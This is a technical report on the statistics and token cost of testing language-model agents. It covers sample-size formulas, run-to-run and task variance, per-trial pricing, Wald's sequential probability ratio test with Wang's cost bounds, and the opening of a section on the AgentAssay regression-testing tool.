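# The Token Cost of Testing Language-Model Agents, and How to Cut It at Equal Statistical Power

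## Why testing an agent takes many runs, and what determines the bill

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in steps. Software called a scaffold gives it tools, memory and a control loop. A coding agent, for example, reads a repository, edits files, runs the tests and edits again until it submits a patch. Developers test agents by giving them problems and counting successes, both before release and whenever they change the model, the prompt or the tools. The same agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random and one different word early on can lead the agent to a different file and a different patch. Testers therefore repeat the attempts and pay for each one.

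A *task* is one problem given to an agent, such as a bug to fix. A *trial* is one complete run of an agent on one task (also called a rollout or trajectory). The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that a trial succeeds. Testers estimate it as the share of trials that succeed. A *judge* grades the trial and can be a program, a person or another language model.

### Nine in ten or eight in ten?

Ten trials are too few to tell reliably whether an update has lowered an agent's pass rate from 90% to 80%. Suppose the developers treat eight or fewer passes as a sign of a drop. If the pass rate is still 90%, they will get a false alarm 26% of the time. If it has fallen to 80%, they will miss the drop 38% of the time.

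Even a perfect score on a few trials leaves an agent's true success rate uncertain. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Wilson score interval for small numbers of trials, because the textbook interval shrinks to zero width when every trial passes or every trial fails. For ten passes out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.72 to 1.00, so the true rate could plausibly be 0.80 or 0.90.

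To design a better test, the developers have to decide how often they will accept each kind of mistake. The *false-alarm rate*, α, is the probability of failing an agent that meets the target (or, when comparing two agents, of reporting a difference where there is none). The *miss rate*, β, is the probability of passing an agent that is worse by the *smallest difference of interest*, δ, the drop in pass rate that the test is designed to detect. *Power* is 1 − β, the probability of detecting that drop when it exists. Here δ is 0.10, and α = 0.05 with β = 0.10 is a common choice.

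A *fixed-sample test* sets the number of trials, n, before it begins. The right n follows from a short argument. Over n independent trials, the observed share of passes scatters around the true pass rate with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The test needs a cut-off below which it condemns the agent. For false alarms to stay at 5%, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations below 0.90, since a normal distribution has 5% of its mass beyond that point. For misses to stay at 10%, the same cut-off must lie 1.282 standard deviations above 0.80. Both conditions can hold only if the two distances together span the gap δ:

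δ = 1.645 × √(p₀(1−p₀)/n) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n)

where p₀ is the target and p₁ = p₀ − δ. Solving for n gives

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1−p₁))) / δ ]²

With 0.90 and 0.80, the square roots are 0.30 and 0.40, and n is 101.3, which rounds up to 102 trials. *Sample sizes required*, in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, works through the same case for a production line. Its manager wants to detect a rise in the defect rate from 10% to 20%, which also requires a sample of 102.

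The cut-off is 85.1%, so an agent fails the test if it passes 86 or fewer of the 102 trials. Because trials come in whole numbers, the actual error rates differ slightly from their targets, at just under 5% for false alarms and about 11% for misses. NIST gives a continuity correction for this, which adds 1/δ trials and brings the total to 112. The uncorrected figure of 102 is a more convenient yardstick.

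All this takes the target of 0.90 as given. Often nobody knows the old version's pass rate that well, and the developers have to measure both versions afresh. Now two estimates scatter instead of one, and their variances add. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse, gives the formula for this case:

n per version = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1−p₀) + p₁(1−p₁)] / δ²

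For 0.90 against 0.80, it gives 215 trials of each version, about twice the earlier number per version and about four times as many trials in total.

The size of δ matters even more, since it enters as a square. The same two formulas, applied to other drops from 0.90, give:

| Drop to detect | Trials, one agent against a known target | Trials per version, both measured afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.70 | 30 | 65 |
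| 0.90 to 0.80 | 102 | 215 |
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 362 | 746 |
| 0.90 to 0.875 | about 1,350 | about 2,730 |

Each halving of δ roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The factor is a little under four here only because results vary less when the pass rate is closer to 0.90 than when it is lower.

### Tasks differ, and so do runs

The formulas above assume that trials are independent, with the same chance of success. This is right when an agent repeats one task, or when each trial uses a new task drawn at random from a large pool. Benchmark testing usually fits neither case, because testers run the agent through a fixed collection of tasks, once or several times. The average score then contains two kinds of noise. Tasks differ in difficulty, so a different collection would have given a different score, and results also vary between runs of the same task.

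For m tasks with k runs each, the variance of the benchmark mean is

between-task variance / m + within-task variance / (m × k)

The between-task variance measures how far the tasks' pass rates spread around their mean. The within-task variance is the average of p(1−p) over the tasks, where p is a task's pass rate. That product is zero for a task the agent always passes or always fails and largest for a task it passes half the time. The number of runs, k, appears only in the within-task term, so repeating runs does not reduce the between-task term.

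Take two benchmarks of 50 tasks, each with a mean pass rate of 0.90. On the steady one the agent nearly always passes most tasks and nearly always fails the rest (between-task variance 0.08, within-task 0.01). On the flaky one most tasks have similar pass rates and could go either way on a given day (0.01 and 0.08). The standard error of the mean, in percentage points, is then:

| Design | Steady benchmark | Flaky benchmark |
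|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 250 tasks, 1 run each | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Spending five times as much on repeat runs barely improves the estimate on the steady benchmark, where only adding tasks helps, but repeats work nearly as well as new tasks on the flaky one.

Benchmarks differ in how much an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports five runs of OpenAI's Astra model on 50 tasks. In the standard set-up, the agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on six tasks in none. Those counts imply a within-task variance of about 0.008 and a between-task variance of about 0.106. One run through the tasks gives a standard error of 4.8 points, and infinitely many runs would reduce it only to 4.6. Results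 varied much more between runs in *AgentLens* (2026). Of 32 test points for a coding agent, 15 passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 gave mixed results, which puts the within-task variance between 0.10 and 0.15. *AgentLens* deliberately used a mid-range model that was inconsistent enough to expose this variance, so the share of mixed results is weak evidence about stronger agents.

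*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to show that going from one run per task to infinitely many can divide the variance by at most 1 + (within-task variance / between-task variance). Across 14 cleanly measured models on 99 programming problems, the median limit was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The models gave single answers to short problems at a setting with little randomness, and agents that take dozens of steps may well vary more.

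One reason to repeat tasks, even though new ones are much better, is that new tasks cost money to write and check. With that cost included, Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition on their benchmark becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 model answers. Another reason is that estimating within-task variance takes more than one run. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot of two or three runs to find out which kind of benchmark one has.

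A developer who only wants to know whether an update has hurt the agent on *these* tasks can drop the between-task term. That leaves within-task variance / (m × k), so doubling the repeats halves the variance. On the 26 engineering tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), three runs of Sonnet 5.5 gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the mean score with the task set held fixed. That interval does not show how well the model would do on new tasks. Pooling all runs as if they were independent gives an interval of the wrong width for both the fixed set and new tasks. On the programming problems of Zhou and colleagues, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

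*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of run-to-run noise in agents. It covers 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, using three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words). The researchers ran each of the twelve combinations on all 500 tasks ten times. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, because the hardware and software that serve the model introduce small differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and then diverged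 over a phrase, after which one run fixed the bug and the other put its patch in the wrong place.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 full runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% false-alarm rate. A full run is 500 trials, so these comparisons take 4,500 and 18,000 trials per agent, respectively. Those totals are enough only for claims about these 500 bugs.

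Judges can also add noise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one unchanged configuration on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task benchmark where a language model writes fresh grading criteria each time. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task passed independently with a probability equal to the average pass rate, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and tasks that consistently pass or fail should have made it much lower. Either almost no tasks had consistent outcomes, or something raised or lowered results across whole runs. The variance formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which D'Oro and colleagues dispute for computer-use benchmarks. Tasks inside one application share menus and navigation, so an agent tends to pass or fail them together, and 100 such tasks provide less information than 100 unrelated ones.

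### What one trial costs

The number of trials is only half of the bill:

bill = trials × (agent tokens + judge tokens + environment cost)

with each item in the bracket expressed in money, as an average per trial. Token costs need a further breakdown, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token:

token cost = new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

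At every step, an agent's scaffold sends the model the entire history so far, including files, test logs and earlier replies. The provider caches the part it has already processed and charges much less for reading it again. In the coding sessions behind *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), which averaged 13 turns, cached tokens made up 94.1% of all input.

Prices differ widely by type of token. For short contexts, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for input to GPT-6 Astra, $12.50 for input that it also writes to the cache, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output, so an output token costs 200 times as much as a cached one.

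In a made-up but plausible trial, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra reads 940,000 cached tokens and 60,000 new ones and writes 15,000. The cached input costs $0.94, the new input $0.75 at the cache-write price, and the output $0.75, for a total of $2.44. Pricing all the input at the headline rate would have given a total of $10.75. The judge, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000, which adds $0.11. Renting a 4 GB container for the agent's 40 minutes of work adds $0.24. One trial then costs $2.79, the 102-trial test about $285, and the 430-trial comparison of two versions about $1,200. These totals are for one pass rate, and a team that wants a separate verdict on each of 50 tasks pays 50 times as much.

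The price of a trial varies widely. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, but the 7,605 trials in the same report cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. At those prices, a 102-trial test costs between $3 and about $1,500, so whether it is worth economising on depends mostly on the agent's price per trial.

The cost varies between runs even when the same agent repeats the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. Tasks that every model failed also generally cost more than tasks that every model solved. A method that skips a third of the trials may therefore save less than a third of the money, because the skipped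 trials may be the cheaper ones.

Using fewer tokens does not always lower the bill. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested tools that shorten what a coding agent reads, and checked them against the provider's actual charges. The most aggressive tool removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs but raised the cost by 6.8%. Tool outputs made up only about 3% of the cost, while writing to and reading from the cache made up about 80%. An agent that misses something it needed also takes extra turns, each of which sends the whole history again. Both researchers work at a company, PointFive. Their runs were short, averaging around 4.5 turns, so the exact shares will differ elsewhere. Testers should therefore measure cost in money, including every price the provider charges.

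The judge and the environment can be the largest costs of a test, though they are small in the example above. *PaperBench* asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers and grades them against thousands of criteria. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an attempt at one paper cost about $400 in model calls and $66 to grade with a small judge model. With the larger model o1 as the judge, grading alone would have cost about $830, twice as much as the attempt. On MLE-bench, where agents train models for 24 hours per task, rented graphics processors accounted for roughly half of a $5,500 run. Repeating runs multiplies all these costs. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, eight times instead of once would raise its cost from about $40,000 to $320,000.

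### Why one cannot simply watch and stop

Ordinary statistical tests become unreliable if a developer tries to save on expensive trials by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the answer seems clear. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true value when it is computed once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. If the developer recomputes it after every trial and stops the first time it excludes the target, each look adds another opportunity for error, and the overall chance of a false result rises above 5%.

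Medical statisticians worked out the damage decades ago. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, from 1978, tabulates the overall false-alarm rate for repeated tests at the 5% level when there is in truth no difference:

| Number of looks | Overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

The rate grows by less than 5% per look because each look reuses all the earlier data, but it never stops growing. The gap between the observed and true pass rates, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as trials accumulate and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. The table assumes normally distributed measurements and equally spaced looks, though the paper notes that other kinds of data behave much the same. A developer who checks the results after each of the 102 trials therefore has a false-positive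 rate closer to 37% than 5%. With pass-or-fail results, the textbook interval is even worse at the start, because after one trial it has zero width and excludes 0.90 whether the agent passed or failed.

The less obvious version of this mistake is to run another batch when the planned trials give a borderline result. This second look at the data raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%.

A test can still stop early, but its stopping rule must account in advance for repeated checks of the results. Abraham Wald's sequential test does this by setting its stopping boundaries for the whole sequence of results.

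### Where the savings can come from

Sequential tests reduce the number of trials but not the cost of each trial, and they save most when the agent is clearly good or clearly bad. Noise reduction also reduces the number of trials, by shrinking the variance in the sample-size formula. For instance, testing two versions on the same tasks cancels much of the variation in task difficulty, and in games one can subtract part of the luck from the score. Running fewer tasks lowers m, but the remaining tasks may no longer represent the full set.

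Other methods make each trial cheaper without changing the number of trials. Stopping a run that is unlikely to succeed saves agent tokens and environment time, and the savings can be large because failed runs tend to be long. Cheaper judges lower the cost of grading, and cheaper stand-in models lower the cost of running the agent, but both can err consistently in one direction, and extra trials won't average out that error.

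A test also uses fewer tokens if it only has to detect a larger drop. With the same method, detecting a drop from 0.90 to 0.70 takes 30 trials, while detecting a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 102. A reduction in tokens therefore counts as a saving only in an *equal-power comparison*, where both methods answer the same question with the same α, β and δ.

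## Certifying a pass rate with Wald's sequential test

In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald found a way to check the evidence after every observation without losing control of the error rates. He described the method, now called the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). He developed it for quality control in manufacturing, but it also applies to agents, with trials in place of manufactured parts. Wang (2026) builds on it in *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* to calculate how many tokens a tester must use to certify that a system whose answers vary randomly, such as a language model, meets a target pass rate.

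### Two thresholds and a running total

The developers choose a target pass rate, p₀ = 0.90, and a lower rate, p₁ = 0.80, that marks a drop they want to detect. An agent at 0.90 or above should pass the test, and one at 0.80 or below should fail. Either verdict is acceptable for an agent between the two rates. Some gap is unavoidable, because distinguishing a pass rate of 0.90 from 0.8999 would take tens of millions of trials.

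After each trial, the tester works out how much likelier the results so far would be if the agent's pass rate were 0.80 than if it were 0.90. A pass is 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 times as likely, and a failure is 0.20/0.10 = 2 times as likely. Multiplying these factors together, one per trial, gives the *likelihood ratio*. Its logarithm is easier to follow because it turns the product into a running total, to which each trial adds a fixed amount:

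pass: ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118

failure: ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693

One failure outweighs almost six passes. The test ends when the total reaches either of two boundaries, which depend only on the error rates:

fail the agent at ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89

pass the agent at ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

Until then, the tester runs another trial. The quickest possible endings are five failures in a row or 20 passes in a row. Here is a less tidy sequence:

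| Trials | Results | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | three passes | −0.35 |
| 4 | failure | 0.34 |
| 5–8 | four passes | −0.13 |
| 9 | failure | 0.56 |
| 10–11 | two passes | 0.33 |
| 12–13 | two failures | 1.71 |
| 14 | pass | 1.59 |
| 15–16 | two failures | 2.98 |

The total is now above 2.89, so the agent fails the test after 16 trials, six of which were failures. The fixed-sample test would have run another 86 trials.

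### Why the boundaries limit both errors

Any sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary has a total of at least 2.89. This means a likelihood ratio of at least 18, so the sequence is at least 18 times as probable from an agent at 0.80 as from one at 0.90. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the test is at least 18 times as likely to fail the worse agent as the better one. Since no probability exceeds 1, the chance of failing the better agent is at most 1/18, or 5.6%. The same argument at the lower boundary limits the miss rate to 10.5%. Both limits hold however often the tester checks the results, because the sums include every point at which the test could stop.

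The test's error guarantees also hold for agents outside the gap. To show this, Wang considers two agents, where the better one passes every trial that the worse one passes. The better agent's running total never exceeds the worse agent's, so it can fail the test only if the worse agent also fails. An agent at 0.95 therefore has a lower false-alarm rate than one at 0.90.

The limits of 5.6% and 10.5% are slightly above the 5% and 10% that the developers asked for. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's boundaries are approximations and guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, so at most one can exceed its target. A tester who needs a guarantee on each rate can use ln(1/α) = 3.00 and ln(β) = −2.30 instead, which adds about two trials to the average. When a release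 depends on the result, there seems to be little reason to use the approximate boundaries just to save those trials.

### How many trials to expect

The average length follows from a simple identity, also due to Wald: the expected total at the end equals the expected number of trials times the average step. For an agent at 0.90, the average step is

0.90 × (−0.118) + 0.10 × 0.693 = −0.0367

The test ends near −2.25 in 95% of cases and near 2.89 in 5%, so the expected final total is −1.99. Dividing this by the average step per trial gives about 54 trials. For an agent at 0.80, the average step is +0.0444 and the expected final total is 2.38, which also gives about 54 trials.

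Near 0.855 the average step is zero, so the evidence drifts in neither direction and the test ends only when chance carries the total to a boundary. For a walk without drift, the expected number of steps is the product of the distances to the two boundaries divided by the variance of a step, here 2.25 × 2.89 / 0.0816, or about 80. Applying Wald's approximations to other pass rates gives:

| True pass rate | Expected trials | Chance of failing the test |
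|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 29 | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 54 | 5% |
| 0.855 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.80 | 54 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 23 | over 99% |

The fixed-sample test takes 102 trials in every row. At the $2.79 per trial of the earlier example, the SPRT would cut the expected cost from about $285 to $150 for an agent at either threshold. The saving is smallest for an agent between the two thresholds. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, similarly notes that comparing two closely matched models may take almost the full benchmark.

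These averages are slightly too low because the formulas assume the total lands exactly on a boundary. A failure adds 0.69 at once, so the total usually overshoots the upper boundary when it crosses it, and part of the last trial's evidence is wasted. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) gives exact figures for failure rates of 10% and 20%, which correspond to pass rates of 0.90 and 0.80. With both error rates at 5%, the exact average near the worst point is 107 trials, compared with 106 from Wald's formula.

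Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the waste by scaling up the evidence from each trial as far as the error guarantee allows. In tests that stop only to reject, this saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the sample when the measurements were normally distributed. They report a smaller gain with yes-or-no data drawn from a finite list.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of a given SPRT needs fewer trials on average when the true pass rate is at either threshold, 0.90 or 0.80. Anderson notes in *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that this optimality holds only at those two values. A real agent's pass rate may well be 0.86, where other tests finish sooner.

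### Long tests and caps

A developer can't budget for the longest test from the average of 54 trials, because some tests run much longer. In exact calculations by Novikov and colleagues, one SPRT in a hundred takes more than 410 trials when the pass rate is about 0.86 and both error rates are 5%. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs 135. With both error rates at 10%, the figures are 224 and 86. The design with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 falls between these two cases. At $2.79 per trial, a test of 410 trials costs over $1,100.

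The obvious remedy is to cap the number of trials. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) reports that Wald proposed such a cap, and that the boundaries can stay almost unchanged unless the cap is tight. The cap's effect on the error rates depends on the verdict given to a test that reaches it.

Wang suggests returning "Inconclusive" when a test reaches the cap. This can't make a wrong verdict more likely, because the cap only cuts some tests short, but it does make a right one less likely. Treating the running total as a continuous random walk suggests that with a cap of 102, about one in seven tests of a 0.90 agent and one in ten tests of a 0.80 agent would end undecided. The developers must still decide what to do with the agent. If they release it, they are treating "Inconclusive" as a pass, so the false-alarm rate doesn't rise but the miss rate goes from 10% to somewhere between 10% and 20%. If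 they block the release, the miss rate doesn't rise but false alarms become more common. If they repeat the test until it gives a verdict, each new test adds another chance of error.

Choosing the boundaries and the cap together works better. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) does this so that both stated error rates hold. In its t-tests, which compare averages of measurements, the average sample was about 70–80% of the cap when the true difference was large, and 85–90% when the difference was small enough for a fixed-sample test to miss it half the time. Novikov and colleagues computed the tests with the lowest worst-case average sample size. With both error rates at 5%, their test averages 95 trials at the pass rate where it needs the most, and never exceeds 308. That maximum is still more than twice the 135 trials of the fixed-sample test, so a developer with a hard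 limit near 135 has to give up much of the saving.

The fixed-sample test can stop early without changing its verdicts or error rates. It fails an agent that passes 86 or fewer of 102 trials, so the 16th failure or the 87th pass settles the verdict. Stopping there saves about 5% of the trials when the agent's pass rate is 0.90 and a little over 20% when it is 0.80.

### The price of a certificate in tokens

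Wang calculates the cost of this testing. He models the system under test as a *stochastic oracle*, a black box that answers each query with a random reply from a fixed distribution. A scoring rule marks each reply right or wrong. The oracle's reliability, which for an agent is the pass rate, is its average score over queries drawn from a stated distribution.

*Certification token complexity* is the lowest expected token cost of any procedure that is certain to stop and keeps both error rates at or below ε. This limit must hold for every oracle at or above the target and every oracle at or below the lower threshold. Wang uses α and β for the prices of query and reply tokens. This report keeps them as error rates, so Wang's ε corresponds to setting α = β = ε.

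The upper bound comes from running an SPRT and adding up the bill:

expected cost = expected trials × expected cost per trial

This is correct even though agents' failed runs tend to cost more than their successful ones, because the decision to run another trial depends only on past results, not on what the next trial will cost. The average cost per trial must be that of the agent under test, though, and a worse agent may well have a higher average. Wang counts only query and reply tokens, so a tester has to add the agent's other costs.

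Wang bounds the expected number of trials by adding the largest possible overshoot to the distance to the boundary and dividing by the average step. For 0.90 against 0.80 with ε = 0.05, this gives at most 119 trials for an agent at the target and 98 for one at the lower threshold, which is not much below the 135 of the fixed-sample test. The bound is loose partly because Wang sets the boundaries as if the permitted error were ε/2, which the proof does not need. By Wald's approximation, Wang's test averages about 95 trials for an agent at the target, while boundaries at ±ln(1/ε) would keep the same guarantee with about 74.

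The lower bound is more interesting. It limits how much any tester can learn from one trial. The average step of the running total at a threshold measures the information that one trial provides for telling the two pass rates apart (the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written D). A verdict with small errors requires a certain amount of information, and no processing of the results can produce more than the trials supplied. Wang concludes that

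expected trials ≥ D(1 − ε ‖ ε) / D(target ‖ lower threshold)

where the numerator approaches ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks. The upper bound has the same leading term, so for very small errors no procedure needs appreciably fewer trials than the SPRT.

The same argument works with unequal error rates. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, it gives a minimum of 54.4 trials at a pass rate of 0.90 and 53.5 at 0.80. These are again Wald's approximations, which assume an SPRT with no overshoot. So no test of this kind can save more than about 47% of the 102 trials for an agent at either threshold, and the 34 trials that Bhardwaj gives for a degraded agent in this case can't be achieved. The minimum applies to tests that use only passes and failures, so a tester who can extract more evidence from each run may need fewer trials.

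### Confidence is cheap, precision is expensive

Suppose the developers want both errors to be ten times rarer, with α = 0.005 and β = 0.01. Wald's approximation of the average number of trials rises from 54 to 124 if the true pass rate is at the target, and from 54 to 117 if it is at the lower threshold. Each further tenfold cut in both error rates adds about 63 trials at the target and 52 at the lower threshold. The increase is constant because the likelihood ratio is a product, which grows or shrinks by a roughly constant factor per trial. Making an error ten times rarer requires one more factor of ten. A fixed-sample test needs 291 trials for the same α and β, so the sequential test saves more as the error limits become stricter.

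A narrower gap requires more trials. For 0.90 against 0.85, with the original error rates, the expected numbers of trials are about 183 and 194, roughly three and a half times as many as before. Narrowing the gap reduces the evidence from each trial in two ways. Each pass or failure moves the running total less, because it is nearly as likely under one pass rate as under the other. The upward and downward moves also cancel more completely, because agents with the two pass rates produce almost the same mix of passes and failures. Both effects are proportional to the gap δ, so the average step shrinks with δ² and the number of trials grows with 1/δ². Wang's bounds and the fixed-sample formula also have this form. For a small δ, sequential testing cuts the number of trials by about half, but the number still grows with 1/δ².

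### A tester who picks the cheap tasks

Wang's lower bound allows a tester to choose each query based on earlier answers, but it counts queries, not tokens. Wang converts it to tokens by multiplying by the average number of tokens per query, although such a tester could choose queries that use fewer tokens than average.

Suppose half the tasks use 20,000 tokens and half use 2,000, for an average of 11,000, and that a drop in reliability shows up equally on both, as Wang's formula for pass-or-fail scores assumes. A tester who runs only the 2,000-token tasks needs the same number of trials but uses less than a fifth of the supposed minimum number of tokens. The lower bound on trials still holds, but the lower bound on tokens holds only if all tasks use the same number of tokens or if the tester has to draw tasks at random as the evaluation prescribes. Wang's conclusion lists unequal query costs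 as an open problem.

Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, had already found the right form of the bound for a related problem. As the permitted error tends to zero, the minimum cost is the logarithm of one over that error, divided by the best achievable ratio of expected information to expected cost. With only two hypotheses, the tester should use the type of query that gives the most information per token. With more than two, a mixture of types may be best, and scoring each query separately by information per unit of cost can perform badly. In simulations with 32 hypotheses in their earlier *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs*, the correct rule cost up to 90% less than scoring queries separately.

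Their result requires the tester to know how every type of query would behave under every hypothesis, which agent developers rarely know. An update may break only the long tasks that use many tokens, and a test made up of short tasks would then pass it with high confidence. Without this knowledge, the safe choice is to draw tasks at random and accept the average token use per task.

### Order, luck and judges

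Wang's SPRT draws a task at random for every trial, independently of earlier draws. The trials are therefore independent and have the same chance of success, even when some tasks are far harder than others. The test's guarantee no longer holds if the tasks are run in order from a fixed list. Suppose the target is a 90% pass rate and an agent exactly meets it, always passing 90 of 100 tasks and always failing the other 10. If five of the tasks it fails come first, the test fails the agent after five trials, every time it is run. If 20 tasks it passes come first, the test passes the agent after 20 trials, and would also pass an agent that succeeds on those 20 and fails the other 80.

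Drawing tasks at random from the list and putting each one back restores Wang's conditions, but some tasks will come up twice while others never run. Shuffling the list and running each task once avoids the repeats, but the draws are no longer independent. If the agent fails the first five tasks in the example above, it will fail only five of the remaining 95, so the chance of failure on the next task drops from 10% to 5.3%. Fischer and Ramdas describe a method from election audits for this case. After each draw, the tester recalculates what the remaining items must average if the whole list is exactly on target, then compares the next result with that average.

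*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses evidence of this type on a fixed benchmark in random order and finds that the SPRT's error guarantee carries over but its optimality does not. The saving can still be large when the difference between the models is large. In a comparison of a language model with one about a tenth of its size, it took 79.5% fewer questions than the full sample to show that the larger model was better on at least one group of questions. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) states the underlying assumption that each model has a fixed score on each item and the order of the items is the only source of randomness. An agent's score on a task varies from run to run, so for agents such a test certifies the score that one complete pass through the list would have given, which may differ from the average over many passes.

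Developers often run many trials in parallel and read the results as they arrive, which can reintroduce the ordering problem. If failed runs take longer, the early results contain too many passes, and the test may certify an agent before its failures have come in. Counting trials in the order they started, and waiting for the slow ones, avoids this. It requires a few extra trials, because some are always still running when the test reaches a decision.

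The false-alarm guarantee doesn't require fully independent trials. For an agent with a pass rate of 0.90, each trial multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 2 = 1 on average. The ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays there, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound also holds for dependent trials as long as the chance of a pass, given everything so far, never drops below 0.90. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) bases a sequential certificate on a condition of this kind and shows that the SPRT is a special case. In the paper's checks, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 4.71%. An outage at the model provider that makes a dozen trials fail in a row violates this weaker condition too, so testers should decide beforehand how to treat such failures.

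The same researchers show that two attempts at a job can be far from independent. When two copies of one model handled a job in succession, both failed on 90% of the jobs where at least one failed. A tester who ran each randomly drawn task twice and entered both results in the SPRT could be counting much of the evidence twice.

The test certifies the pass rate as scored by the judge, so the judge's errors affect the result. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 then appears to have one of 0.86, close to the rate at which the evidence favors neither hypothesis on average. By Wald's approximations, the agent fails the test about 37% of the time, although the nominal false-alarm rate is still 5%. Running more trials does not correct this bias. Wang's proof also requires a fixed scoring rule, so it does not cover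 a judge model that its provider updates during the test or one that writes new grading criteria for each run.

The two thresholds also have to be fixed, and they must not come from a handful of trials. An old version with a true pass rate of 0.90 will pass exactly 19 of 20 trials 27% of the time. If the developers then set the target at 0.95 and the lower threshold at 0.85, an unchanged agent fails the SPRT about half the time. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports the same problem in agents that save tokens by replaying stored sequences of steps. It used an SPRT to decide when a stored sequence was reliable enough to replace the live steps, with a threshold estimated from live runs. When the estimate came from 20 or fewer runs, the test wrongly accepted, across a range of settings, 10% to 40% of sequences that were slightly too unreliable to be worth reusing. A developer without a well-measured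 target therefore has to run the old version again alongside the new one and use a test that allows for the uncertainty in both pass rates.

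## AgentAssay: checking whether a new version has got worse

AgentAssay is an open-source Python package that tests whether a new version of an agent has *regressed*, meaning that it performs worse than the old one. Bhardwaj released it in March 2026 with a paper reporting 78% to 100% lower testing costs with the same error guarantees. A 100% saving means the test runs no new trials.

Five techniques produce the savings. AgentAssay compares the two versions' behavior as well as their pass rates, sets the number of trials from a small calibration sample, reuses stored runs, starts its sequential test from earlier results, and replaces some of the agent's runs with runs of a cheaper model.

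The published figures differ between versions. In the record dated 3 March, Bhardwaj gives 6,500 trials, a cost of $59.64 and a detection rate of 79%. A fuller text of the paper gives 7,605 trials, $227 and 86%, though a figure caption still has the old 79%. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists seven releases of the software, the last on 17 April. On the April project page, Bhardwaj advertises "83% less cost" but still cites the March paper and reports no new experiments.

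### Pass, fail or inconclusive

To test one version against a target, AgentAssay runs n trials and computes a 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above the target and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval contains the target, the verdict is inconclusive.

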